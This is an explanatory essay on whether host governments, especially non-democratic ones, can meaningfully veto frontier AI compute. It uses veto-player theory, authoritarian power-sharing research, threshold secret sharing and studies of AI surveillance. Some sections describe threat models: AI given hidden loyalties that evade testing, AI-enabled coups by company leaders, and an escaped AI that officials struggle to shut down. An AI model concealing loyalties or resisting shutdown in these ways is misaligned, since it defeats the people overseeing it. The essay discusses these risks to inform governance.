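# Government vetoes over frontier AI compute in states without separation of powers

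## What is a government key over AI compute?

A government key over AI compute is a state's power to stop large AI computations on its territory. "Compute" means processing power, that is, the chips and the time on them that a company needs to train or run an AI model. The most capable models need so much of it that companies gather the chips in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Researchers, legislators and at least one head of an AI company have proposed that governments hold a power to halt work in these data centres or block its results, partly as a check on the companies. Most of these proposals are American and are based on the assumption that a judge can overrule a minister. In many states no judge can do so, and some of those states host large data centres.

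### Why a state can control frontier compute

Frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that it takes to train or run the most capable models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from a research institute that tracks the industry, gives a sense of the quantity: training xAI's model Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. The compute that goes into training frontier models grows about fivefold a year, and the buildings have grown to match. At the head of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) stands the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. (These are estimates from satellite images, permits and similar evidence, and the institute reckons that about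 a fifth of them are off by more than a factor of 1.4.)

Few sites are this large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. They also cluster in a few countries. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted around 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China around 15%.

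*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why a state can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. A large cluster is hard to hide. An authority can keep people away from chips, which it can hardly do with an algorithm or a copied model. Officials can count chips and measure what the chips do. A few firms dominate the key steps of the complex chip supply chain, which cannot expand quickly.

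An official who finds a building still doesn't know what is running inside it. As the same paper points out, the owner would have to monitor the machines, report on them, and separate AI work from everything else they do. A newer weakness is that developers may learn to spread one training run over many smaller clusters. Rahman (2026) warns of this in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, while agreeing that frontier-scale data centres are too big to hide. A regulator who found one of those clusters might be unable to prove that it was part of anything larger. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a compute threshold restrains dangerous AI only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. Developers still prefer big clusters because chips in one place exchange data faster, so a state that wants to control the frontier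 knows roughly where to look.

### A key in law and a key in the chips

A key is a power that its holder must use before a given computation is legally allowed, or technically able, to run. For example, a law could require a company to get a licence before any training run above a certain size, and make it an offence to run without one. The ministry that grants the licence holds the key. It need not send inspectors to every site, since many developers rent their compute. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that the firms renting it out keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. That works less well where the company training the model also runs the data centre, because it would have to enforce the rules against itself.

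The United States came close to a legal key in 2026, though over the release of models rather than over compute. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models on June 12, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for approval by the end of the month. A bipartisan bill goes further and would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

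Orders of this kind still need someone to obey them. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked what would happen if American officials tried to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. On-site backup power had also kept data centres running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. If the company would not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go to court.

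In the technical version of a government key, chips stop working without an approval. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could automatically block the training of particularly risky models beyond a low compute limit. Such a key would constrain even an operator (the company that runs the compute) that chose to defy the law. It is unclear whether anyone can build one to the necessary standard, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that existing policy instruments assume this is feasible without demonstrating it.

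The host government is the government of the territory where the compute is located. It may not be the government of the operator's home country, and its citizens may have little access to the machines, but it always controls the local land, roads, power lines and police.

### Veto and command

A veto is the power to stop a computation but not to order one, whereas command is the power to make a computation run for one's own purposes. If every large training run needs a ministry's licence, the ministry can withdraw the licence halfway through, and the company must shut the run down. But the ministry cannot start a run, choose the data, or use the finished model to read the opposition's mail. For that it would need engineers, the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and either the operator's cooperation or a way to do without it.

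In most proposals, a government key is a veto over AI compute. Much of the appeal is that a body with only a veto cannot use the AI to rule, although it can do a lot of harm by using the veto too often.

In practice, the two powers are closer than their definitions suggest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that non-democratic governments with large data centres on their soil could in principle expropriate them and use the AI inside for their own ends. He rates this danger below that of a state like China, which develops frontier models itself, since seizing a data centre does not enable a government to build the next model. The government could still run the current one. A ruler may also get much of what command offers without using force, because a company that needs an approval will make concessions to get it,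 as the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, points out about model licensing.

### The case for a host-government veto

The case for a government key starts from the fear that the leaders of an AI company could use its systems to seize a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could happen. People who want to seize a state have always needed the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse. AI that does their work removes that obstacle. According to the paper, the danger is greatest where AI systems are loyal only to the head of an institution, where someone has given them a hidden loyalty that tests do not find, or where a small group has exclusive access to AI capabilities. The leaders of a frontier AI company could be in all three positions at once.

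Others have since described the fear more concretely. In December 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed Hadshar about a scenario in which the executives of a single AI company come to dominate the United States and eventually the world, after their AI pulls far ahead of everyone else's. Anthropic later gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, in a programme called Glasswing. *The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this arrangement fitted the Forethought description of exclusive access, but granted that the restriction was defensible. A writer in the law and policy journal Just Security concluded from the same episode that the US government had become dependent on, and exposed to, a single company.

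If a company tried to seize power, its advantage over the state would be AI labour, which runs on chips at known addresses. A government with a veto could halt the computation and take away that workforce without having to outwit it. The company has no army, police force or recognised right to rule.

The step assumes that officials notice the plot, which a hidden loyalty would make difficult, and that they act before it succeeds, which the findings of Colgan and colleagues make doubtful even for the United States. A host can also stop only the work that runs on its own soil, so a company with sites in several countries could lose one and carry on in the others. These limits seem serious, but better law and monitoring could ease them, and a slow check on a company is still worth having.

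In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later 2026 essay, Amodei wants the government to have the power to block companies, including his own, from deploying models that present unacceptable risks. He would limit that power to four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The list does not include a company seizing power, which he would guard against mainly by separating power inside the companies, through bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also asks for protection against political favouritism in the use of the blocking power, and worries that AI cannot safely be entrusted entirely to either governments or companies.

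His earlier essay raises a harder problem for the host-government veto. It ranks those who might misuse AI to seize power, from most to least severe: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. If that order is right, a veto held by a non-democratic host gives it power over companies that are less dangerous than it is. The Forethought report also expresses concern about heads of state as well as executives, warning that "CEOs or government officials could demand exclusive access" to the strongest systems.

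### What the argument assumes about government

The usual answer to that worry is separation of powers, in which courts, legislature and executive can each refuse the others without being removed or punished for it. This protection matters most, because a judge who loses the post or goes to prison for ruling against the president is not a separate power in any useful sense.

Suppose a licensing ministry holds the veto in a country with such an arrangement, and the president wants to use a company's models against political rivals. The ministry can withhold its approval. If the president overrules the ministry, someone can sue, and the legislature can cut off funds or change the law. The company can also sue if the president tries to ruin it for political reasons. A writer in Just Security relied on this kind of check when arguing that an American permit system without plausible backing in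 statute would be "immediately frustrated by the courts". Amodei also relies on it when he suggests that judges, or a legal review panel, might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. In both cases "the government" means several bodies, and the safety of the arrangement depends on their ability to refuse one another.

If a ministry cannot refuse the ruler, its veto works differently, even under the same licence and statute. The ministry can still stop a company that moves against the ruler, and will probably do so eagerly. If the company is working for the ruler, nobody uses the veto. If the ruler wants to turn the AI on the population, the only official with the power to stop it is one whom the ruler can dismiss at will. The veto can also weaken gradually, because a regulator who depends on the ruler can let one training run go under-reported, and then another, without ever receiving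 an order.

In a state without separation of powers, the ruler can still use a government key to stop an AI company, so the country is safer from a coup by its AI executives than a country without such a veto. That protection lasts as long as the company and the ruler want different things. The key does not protect the country from the ruler, but the law that created it may not show this, because its text can be identical to the law in a country with separation of powers.

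### Kinds of regime

States without separation of powers differ in who controls the ministry. In a party-state, a single ruling party directs the offices of the state. China is the leading example and the most important one for AI, because it develops frontier models as well as hosting data centres. In a ruling monarchy, such as Saudi Arabia, the royal family runs the government, and the king appoints the cabinet, the consultative assembly and the senior judges.

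A dominant-party system holds elections, but one party stays in power for decades and can usually change the rules. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore since 1959, and since independence it has held enough seats in parliament to amend most of the constitution alone. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments and policy, rather than a party, family or army acting collectively. Belarus under Alexander Lukashenko is a fairly clear case.

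Scholars dispute these labels. The V-Dem Institute classes Singapore as an electoral autocracy, while the Economist Intelligence Unit rates it a flawed democracy. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz class both China and Singapore as party regimes in their widely used dataset of autocracies, although only Singapore's officials face opposition members in parliament. A country's classification can also change. The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in 2018 that China under Xi Jinping was returning to personalistic rule, which would mean that the party had lost some of its power to refuse its leader.

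Independence is a matter of degree in democracies too. The June 12 order against Anthropic rested on export controls, according to an October 2026 analysis in the legal journal Lawfare, and the models came back on July 1. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system behind the order arbitrary and suspected a grudge, since the administration had been feuding with the company for almost a year over limits on the military use of its models. The suspicion is hard to test from outside. According to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finalised its framework for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. An American company can at least sue, and a newspaper can print the accusation. But Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible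 government deployment of AI* describes the existing checks on military, intelligence and police power as weak, and expects AI to weaken them further, because replacing officials with software removes people who could refuse unlawful orders.

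## When do several keyholders count as more than one?

If a ministry cannot refuse the ruler, the natural remedy is to divide the veto among several keyholders. A statute could require a ministry, a technical regulator and a panel of judges each to approve every large training run. But it seems wrong to count these as three vetoes if the ruler can dismiss all three holders at once.

Political scientists have a rule for counting the holders of a veto. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He starts with the institutions named in the constitution and replaces any that a stable majority controls with the parties in that majority. He then drops any player whose preferences lie within the range of the others', since that player would never block a change the others agreed on,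 and calls this step absorption. In his example, an imaginary United States with disciplined parties, the presidency, the House and the Senate would count as a single veto player if one party held all three.

Even when keyholders really disagree, one keyholder's refusal may not block a measure. When François Mitterrand was president of France and the right held parliament, he refused to sign the government's ordinances, which a president from the same camp would have signed. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, over which he had no veto.

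Tsebelis counts players by what they want, so a judge who detests an order but signs it out of fear would still count as a separate player. This is a serious gap for anyone counting keyholders under a ruler who can punish a refusal. Research on power sharing in dictatorships addresses it.

### What it costs a ruler to break a deal

Meng, Paine and Powell (2022), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, reviewed this research and found that most of it was about who gets what. Under their stricter definition, a deal between a ruler and a potential challenger counts as power sharing only if it divides the spoils, such as money, jobs and influence over policy, and also shifts power, so that the ruler would be worse off for breaking the deal. If the ruler could break it without such a consequence, they call it a pure spoils transfer. Their example is the bargain in Arabian oil states such as Saudi Arabia,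 where citizens get well-paid public jobs and forgo political organisation. The people who hold these jobs cannot make the ruler keep providing them.

A seat on a keyholding council can be a transfer of this kind. The holder gets a salary, a title and the right to sign important documents. But the seat carries no power if the ruler can replace the holder the day after a refusal and lose nothing by it.

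Institutions can make it harder for a ruler to break a deal. A ruler who has handed decisions to a legislature or a party must work to take them back. After the revolution of 1688, for example, the English crown could not finance its government without Parliament, partly because each budget lasted one year and did not renew automatically. A court can also deter a ruler, since one who ignores its judgments may frighten investors and lose legitimacy. Meng and colleagues cite the American South, where one party ruled whole states for decades through voter suppression and coercion. Those states still had too much to lose by defying the US Supreme Court when it struck down whites-only primary elections in 1944. The state governments could not dismiss the judges, who belonged to the larger federal system.

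The English budget rule worked because the money ran out if Parliament did nothing. Woodruff (2010) cites the political scientist David Stasavage's point that a veto's effect depends on what happens by default when someone uses it. With compute, if the chips stop unless the keyholders renew their approval every week, a keyholder can refuse by doing nothing, and the ruler has to take some visible step to get round the refusal. If the run instead continues until a keyholder orders a halt, the ruler only has to delay the order.

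Institutions have a weakness that Meng and colleagues call a Catch-22. A ruler's promise to delegate power is credible only if breaking it would have serious consequences for the ruler, but where institutions are weak, a ruler can close a legislature or fill a court with loyalists with few consequences. They cite a model by Powell in which a ruler offers someone a permanent share of the budget but can still try to sabotage the deal before it takes hold. If the sabotage is likely enough to work, the other side refuses. Sudan's generals promised in 2019 to hold elections within 39 months, but nothing forced them to keep their word, and they were still in power in 2022.

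The same reasoning applies to the people a ruler invites to hold a key. A respected judge who expects the ruler to overrule the council has good reason to decline the seat, which may then go to someone more compliant. The institution's age also matters. According to Meng and colleagues, a party that existed before the regime took power usually has its own base, while a party founded by a sitting president is typically the president's personal instrument. A council created by decree to supervise AI compute would look more like the president's party.

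Strong institutions can also deter a ruler from making concessions. A small concession may grow until the ruler has given away far more than intended, which Meng and colleagues call a snowball effect. A ruler who foresees this may never make the concession. For example, an independent panel that starts by licensing training runs could go on to demand records of how the security services use the finished models.

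### Keyholders who can defend themselves

Where institutions are weak, a deal can still hold if the ruler's partners have the means to fight for it. A defence minister other than the ruler, in direct contact with senior officers, can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to take the post away. Rebels who keep their weapons after a civil war can go back to fighting. In northern Iraq, Baghdad risked a fight with the Kurdish militia if it went back on the region's autonomy. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state that they could use to challenge the dictator. By that standard, a technical regulator with no troops, ministry or following of its own does not constrain the ruler.

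But allies strong enough to defend a deal can also overthrow the ruler. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, gives the example of Chad. An agreement in 1979 split the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties, who were to merge their forces. Before the forces merged, the defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

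This danger may be worse with AI compute than with an ordinary ministry. A general whose soldiers guard a data centre has a veto that the ruler cannot easily remove, because the soldiers can keep the ruler's engineers out. The general can also use force to go beyond a veto and run the models for his own purposes, by bringing in other engineers or threatening those already there.

A ruler can foresee this as well. In Paine's model, a ruler may refuse to share power even when sharing enough would buy off the opposition and refusing brings on a revolt. The opposition cannot guarantee that it won't use its new strength, so the ruler may prefer to fight now rather than bargain later from a weaker position. Paine assumes that rulers value survival as a means to the lifetime benefits of office, whereas many theories assume that they put survival first. He deduces his result from a model, so it does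 not show how often rulers make this choice.

Meng and colleagues reduce the problem of power sharing to three conditions. The challenger must be able to punish a ruler who refuses to share power, must be willing to hold back if the ruler does, and must not leave the ruler worse off than the ruler will accept. A civilian regulator usually fails the first condition, while an armed keyholder meets it but may well fail the other two.

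People without guns can punish a government more mildly, by leaving. A study by Yuhua Wang (2015), which Meng and colleagues cite, found that officials in China respect the rule of law more in regions where foreign investors dominate, because foreign investors can move their assets more easily. An AI company can threaten to go elsewhere before it builds a data centre. Once the chips are installed, it cannot remove them without the host's consent, though it can still withhold its engineers and its next model. The threat also protects only what the company cares about. The company might leave if the government seized its property but stay silent if the police used its models against dissidents.

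### Whether keyholders can act together

So far each keyholder has faced the ruler alone. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why rulers might want their supporters to be able to act as a group. In his model, a leader needs captains to win a battle for power and promises them an income afterwards, but is tempted to stop paying once the battle is over. If each captain deals with the leader separately, a cheated captain can withdraw support, but the other captains never find out. Captains expect this, so only a few will join.

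The leader can recruit more captains by bringing them together in a court or council, where all of them learn when the leader has betrayed one. Even when a courtier is merely absent without explanation, the others know something is wrong. Myerson calls the court weak if losing its confidence only leaves the leader without support against the next challenger, and strong if it brings on a challenge at once. In his numerical example, a leader who deals with each captain separately cannot credibly raise any force against a rival with more than about 12 captains. The limit is about 16 with a weak court and about 38 with a strong one. When leaders can freely choose the size of their forces, they settle on 30 captains each, so only a leader with a strong court can compete.

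For keyholders, this suggests that the members of a council should meet regularly, see the same requests and sign in one another's presence. If one fails to appear, the others should treat it as a warning and approve nothing. Members also need a say over who joins, because a ruler who can add five new keyholders overnight does not need to bribe or threaten the existing three. Myerson explains that a leader who could always recruit new supporters freely would have no reason to keep promises to the old ones, so the court has to watch over recruitment.

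Designers of cryptographic systems often try to keep the holders of a divided secret from colluding, which is a reason to keep keyholders apart. Keyholders who never meet cannot conspire, but they also cannot find out that the ruler has threatened one of them. Under a ruler who controls the police, this isolation seems more dangerous than collusion.

In Myerson's argument, the court punishes the leader for cheating its own members, but the leader can cheat someone they regard as an alien without losing their trust. A council of party elders or princes might therefore block the use of AI to spy on its own members and approve its use on everyone else. Its members would be independent of the ruler, but the public would still have no protection.

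Myerson treats rulers like Stalin, who terrorised his own courtiers, as exceptions. Such a ruler prevents supporters from coordinating by making them suspect one another. Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, put more weight on strength. They argue that parties, legislatures and councils help a dictator and his allies share power by reducing secrecy, but only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. In an earlier draft of the article, they say that the stakes of a rebellion are too high for shared expectations to be the main factor. They emphasise instead how power is distributed and what the allies gain from staying loyal.

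In their model, the threat fades as the ruler gets stronger. Suppose governing takes 60% of the power in a country. A ruler who controls 20% needs allies with another 40%, and people outside the coalition hold the remaining 40%. To govern without the ruler, those outsiders need another 20%, so half of the allies (by strength) have to defect. If the ruler's own share rises to 35%, the allies hold only 25%, and four fifths of them have to defect. The council could have the same members and rules in both cases. AI that does the work of soldiers and officials could raise the ruler's share.

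The Soviet Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, is their main historical case. Its formal rules hardly changed between the purges of 1936–38 and Stalin's death in 1953, but the real decisions moved to four to eight people whom Stalin chose. They often met late at night and kept no records. Between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin was often away from Moscow, his colleagues met without him about 40 times a year, with regular procedures, agendas and committees. This is good evidence that Stalin's power had made the rules ineffective. It is also compatible with Myerson's view, because Stalin's absence made it easier for his colleagues to trust one another.

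Boix and Svolik also looked at dictatorships across the second half of the twentieth century. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for 8.5 years on average, and those without one for 6.1. With other factors held constant, the risk of a coup was about one-eighth as high for leaders with a legislature. Part of the reason may be that a dictator who is already secure can safely keep a legislature. If legislatures do help leaders stay in office, a keyholding council that constrains the ruler could also help the ruler stay in power.

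If Myerson is right, a rule that lets keyholders learn of a threat together can do much to keep control of the key divided. If Boix and Svolik are right, the rule helps only keyholders who can punish the ruler for the threat. The Politburo's record suggests that good procedure achieves little without that power.

### What a second and third keyholder add

As an invented example, three keyholders must all approve any use of a cluster, and each refuses an abusive request half the time, independently of the others. All three approve an abusive request in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of cases. Together they therefore stop 87.5% of abusive requests, compared with 50% for a single keyholder.

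Now suppose that in 90% of cases the ruler can dictate to all three at once, for example by calling the person who appointed them. The keyholders decide freely in the remaining 10%, so they stop 10% × 87.5% = 8.75% of abusive requests. A single keyholder in the same position would stop 5%.

| Number of keyholders, all of whom must approve | Abusive requests stopped if all decide freely | Abusive requests stopped if the ruler dictates to all at once in 90% of cases |
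|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8.75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.99% |

Adding keyholders cannot raise the last column above 10%. Reducing the ruler's control helps more. If the ruler could dictate in 80% of cases instead of 90%, a single keyholder would stop 10% of abusive requests, and three would stop 17.5%.

It also helps if the ruler has to capture each keyholder separately. Suppose the ruler still captures each one 90% of the time, but capturing one doesn't make capturing the next more likely. Each keyholder then refuses in 5% of cases, and the three together stop about 14.3% of abusive requests, which is better than 8.75% but still poor.

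The real figures are unknown, and they would change with the request. Keyholders might refuse a massacre more often than a wiretap, but the ruler would also put more pressure on them to approve it. The calculation also treats the ruler's power to dictate as fixed, but a ruler who met refusals in the free cases would probably replace the people responsible, which would shrink the 10%.

### How many should have to agree

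A council need not require unanimity, and cryptography can set exactly how many members must agree. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them reveals it and any smaller number reveals nothing. The secret could be a code that the chips need in order to run. If two pieces should be enough, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the secret, but a single point leaves every height equally possible. A threshold of three uses a curve that takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds follow the same pattern. The actual method uses whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, which makes the secrecy exact.

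Let *n* be the number of keyholders and *t* the number who must approve. To authorise an abusive use, a ruler must capture *t* keyholders. To block a legitimate use, the ruler must leave fewer than *t* willing to approve, which means capturing *n* − *t* + 1. The university lecture notes *Distributed Protocols* give the same number for an attacker trying to stop honest participants from recovering a secret.

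| Rule | Captured keyholders needed to authorise a use | Captured keyholders needed to block a use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The two numbers in each row always add up to *n* + 1, so with a fixed number of keyholders, any step that makes abusive approval harder makes abusive refusal easier by the same amount. Shamir recognised that if everyone has to consent, each member's veto can paralyse the group. Moving from 3 of 3 to 4 of 5 makes both kinds of abuse harder, but only if the ruler does not control the two new members from the start. If the ruler does, they need to capture only two more members to authorise a use and none to block one.

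A lost key has the same effect as a refusal. In a 2025 election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research, three trustees each held part of the key to the results, and all three parts were needed. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that one trustee permanently lost a private key, so the association had to void the election. It then changed the rule so that two of the three keys would be enough, according to heise online's *WTF*. A ruler's appointee could plausibly lose a key on purpose, given that some of the world's leading experts on secret keys can lose one by accident.

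The error to guard against depends on what the ruler can already do. A host government can always stop a computation by cutting off the electricity or sending in the police, so a rule that protects against abusive refusal takes little away from it. This favours a high threshold in a state without separation of powers. On the other side, police at the gate of a data centre attract attention, whereas a single loyal keyholder can hold up a company's work quietly and lawfully until the company gives the ruler what he wants.

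These calculations also assume that each person holds one piece. Shamir describes a company in which signing a cheque takes three pieces. The president holds three and can sign alone, while an ordinary executive needs two colleagues. This is convenient for a company, but in a keyholding council it would let the ruler act alone while the law still described a threshold of three. Whoever creates the pieces has even more power, because in Shamir's method that person starts with the whole secret and needs no pieces.

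### Tests of independence

An outsider can rarely see whether keyholders are free to refuse. A frightened council votes the same way as one that agrees with the ruler, and Meng and colleagues point out that a successful threat never has to be carried out. An outsider can more easily find out who appoints, pays, informs and physically protects each keyholder, and who can dismiss them, and should then compare the answers across keyholders. Three people who depend on the same office for all of these things should count as one keyholder.

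How keyholders are appointed and dismissed probably matters most. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, found that rules on selecting and removing judges are the only formal protections that make judges more independent in practice. These rules work in combination, and their effect is strongest in authoritarian regimes and where the executive faces checks. Both are needed because a ruler who chooses all the judges can pick loyal ones and then safely promise never to remove them, and a judge chosen by someone else will still be cautious if the ruler can remove judges at will.

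The finding gives some hope that law can help even under authoritarian rule, as the designers of independent central banks and of Singapore's elected presidency intended. But it is not a reason to judge a council by its statute. Staton (2009) and a co-author examined thirteen measures of judicial independence and found strong evidence that independence on paper is distinct from independence in practice.

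Pay includes the office's budget as well as the keyholder's salary. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg 2026) describes how legislators in North Carolina halved the administrative budget of the state's chief justice although the state had a surplus. In Kansas, politicians repeatedly tried to change how the state selects judges and to discipline sitting justices after controversial rulings. Both states have competitive elections and a free press. A ruler who faces neither could take away a keyholder's staff, laboratory and inspectors without cutting the salary, and few people outside the office would notice.

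Without inspectors, a keyholder has to rely on what others say about a computation. The security services might describe a surveillance system as a translation tool, and an honest keyholder would approve it. Boix and Svolik treat such secrecy as a central problem of dictatorship, because allies who cannot check the ruler's claims do not know when he has cheated them. A keyholder therefore needs a source of information that the ruler does not control, such as direct access to the machines' records, and permission to share that information with the other members of the council.

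Physical protection is the easiest test to overlook, because the guards outside a keyholder's house look the same whether they are protecting him or detaining him. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut off Mikhail Gorbachev, who was formally in charge of the country's nuclear weapons, at his holiday residence. The test also applies to the keyholder's family and to the device or document that holds the key. If the ruler's police guard all of these, the keyholder still has reason to fear for his safety and his family's, even if no one can legally dismiss him or cut his salary.

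## Does a ruler's veto serve only to keep the ruler in power?

If every keyholder answers to the ruler, the ruler in effect holds the veto alone, and it may protect nobody else. Whether it protects others depends on what the ruler would want to stop and what the ruler can get by threatening to use it.

### From refusing to commanding

Suppose a country requires a ministry's licence for every large training run and every data centre that runs frontier models. The minister reports to the ruler, no court will overturn a refusal, and a foreign company has just built a large data centre outside the capital.

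A veto is meant to prevent computations, and the ruler can start by preventing those of particular people. If a businessman who has fallen out with the ruling family wants to found an AI company, the ministry can reject his application or never answer it. An opposition party that wants a model to check the election count, or a newspaper that wants one to search leaked documents, needs far less compute and no licence. But both have to rent the compute, and the ministry can let the data centre's owner know that next year's licence depends on which customers it accepts.

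The ruler can also approve on conditions. Any careful regulator would set some, such as a ban on training with data about dangerous viruses, which only limits what the company may do. But a ruler might also require the company to reserve 5% of its machines for the interior ministry, or to scan its users' messages for insults to the head of state. Such conditions turn the veto into a power to command, because they make the company run computations for the ruler that it would not otherwise have run. This can happen without any change to the wording of the law. If the ministry asks for a seat on the company's local board for the ruler's nephew, the demand is harder to classify, because it changes no computation that day but will probably make the next demand harder to resist.

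Licensing also gives the ruler information. To judge an application, a ministry has to know what the company plans to train, how large the run is, when it starts and perhaps who the customers are. An honest regulator needs the same details, but a ruler can use them without refusing any application, for example by warning a favoured firm about a competitor. Xu (2020) argues that dictators struggle to choose between repressing people and buying them off because they do not know how each citizen feels about the regime, and that digital surveillance changes that choice. Licence files mostly describe companies, but any customer records in them would also show what individual citizens were paying for.

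The ruler's last step is to threaten a halt that lasts until the operator obeys. As an invented example, suppose a halt costs the operator $50 million a day and costs the host state $5 million a day in taxes and fees. Over ten days, the operator would lose $500 million and the state $50 million. The operator would save money by accepting any demand that costs it less than $500 million, and the ruler can afford to carry out the threat. The threat would be much weaker if the country's banks, hospitals and police all ran on the operator's models, because a halt might then hurt the ruler more than the operator. So the ruler has most leverage over an operator that sells mainly abroad. When the operator gives in, the public register of licences will show only approvals.

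A ruler who gives orders through a company still needs its staff, who can stall, resign or report the demand to head office. A company beyond the ruler's reach can refuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users had also drafted promotional material on how the results might go to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests abroad. OpenAI could ban them without risking its data centres, but the decision would have been harder if those data centres had needed licences from the Chinese government.

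None of these steps is necessary for compute that the state runs itself. A law may exempt the security services, or the ministry may approve whatever they ask for because one person directs both. The licensing power can also enlarge the exempt part. Suppose the state runs one of a country's ten large data centres. If the ministry refuses every new private application and approves eight new state ones, the state will run nine of eighteen, and half of the country's frontier compute will be outside the reach of any real veto. (The state would still have to get the chips and the engineers.)

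### Why AI may raise the stakes

Like the coup plotters in the Forethought report, rulers depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to obey them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. A government therefore cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

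In Madagascar, for example, young people had been protesting since late September 2025 when an elite army unit called CAPSAT joined them. According to DW's *Madagascar* (2025), the unit claimed control of the armed forces and ordered other units to refuse to shoot, and President Andry Rajoelina reportedly fled.

AI could weaken this check before any soldier faces a crowd. The United States Institute of Peace report *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warned that digital control leaves protesters fewer chances to win over people who work for the regime. If the police can identify the organisers before a march, it may never take place, and no troops would have to decide whether to fire. AI could also do the work of soldiers and officials, such as flying drones or reading intercepted messages. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost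 and labour of mass surveillance, and adds that authoritarian states are not the only ones that practise it. The economist Martin Beraja told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) that autocracies might come to look less violent, because better technology lets them stifle unrest before it happens. A drop in visible repression would then be poor evidence that a ruler had become milder.

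Rulers also need money from their people. *Gradual Disempowerment* compares a state funded by AI revenue with a rentier state, which is funded by income from sources such as oil and depends less on its citizens' taxes. Autocrats who needed educated workers had to invest in them, and the paper counts this as a substantial cause of the later move to democracy in South Korea and Taiwan. A ruler who could collect most of the budget from a few licensed data centres would have less reason to invest in workers.

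If AI takes over this work, fewer people will be able to refuse the ruler. Those who remain will mostly be near the machines, such as the engineers, the data centre guards and whoever holds the key. Whether the keyholder can say no would then matter much more than before. This is still a forecast. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in China, control rests on a dense network of people in neighbourhood committees, local government and police stations.

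### What the evidence shows about AI and regime stability

The most careful evidence comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether local police buy AI in response to unrest and whether the AI then reduces unrest. It combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts with 7,837 facial-recognition firms, drawn from almost three million purchasing contracts.

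When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly just before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to events more than preparing for them.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. The researchers instead used the weather, which police cannot control. Some weather makes unrest more likely, especially when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country. The researchers compared how much the same favourable conditions raised unrest in places with more and less police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect by about a quarter. Where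 police had bought cameras along with the AI, the effect fell by at least half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools did not have this effect, so differences in wealth or management are unlikely to explain the result. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This is direct but modest evidence that AI can replace some of the people a ruler would otherwise need on the street.

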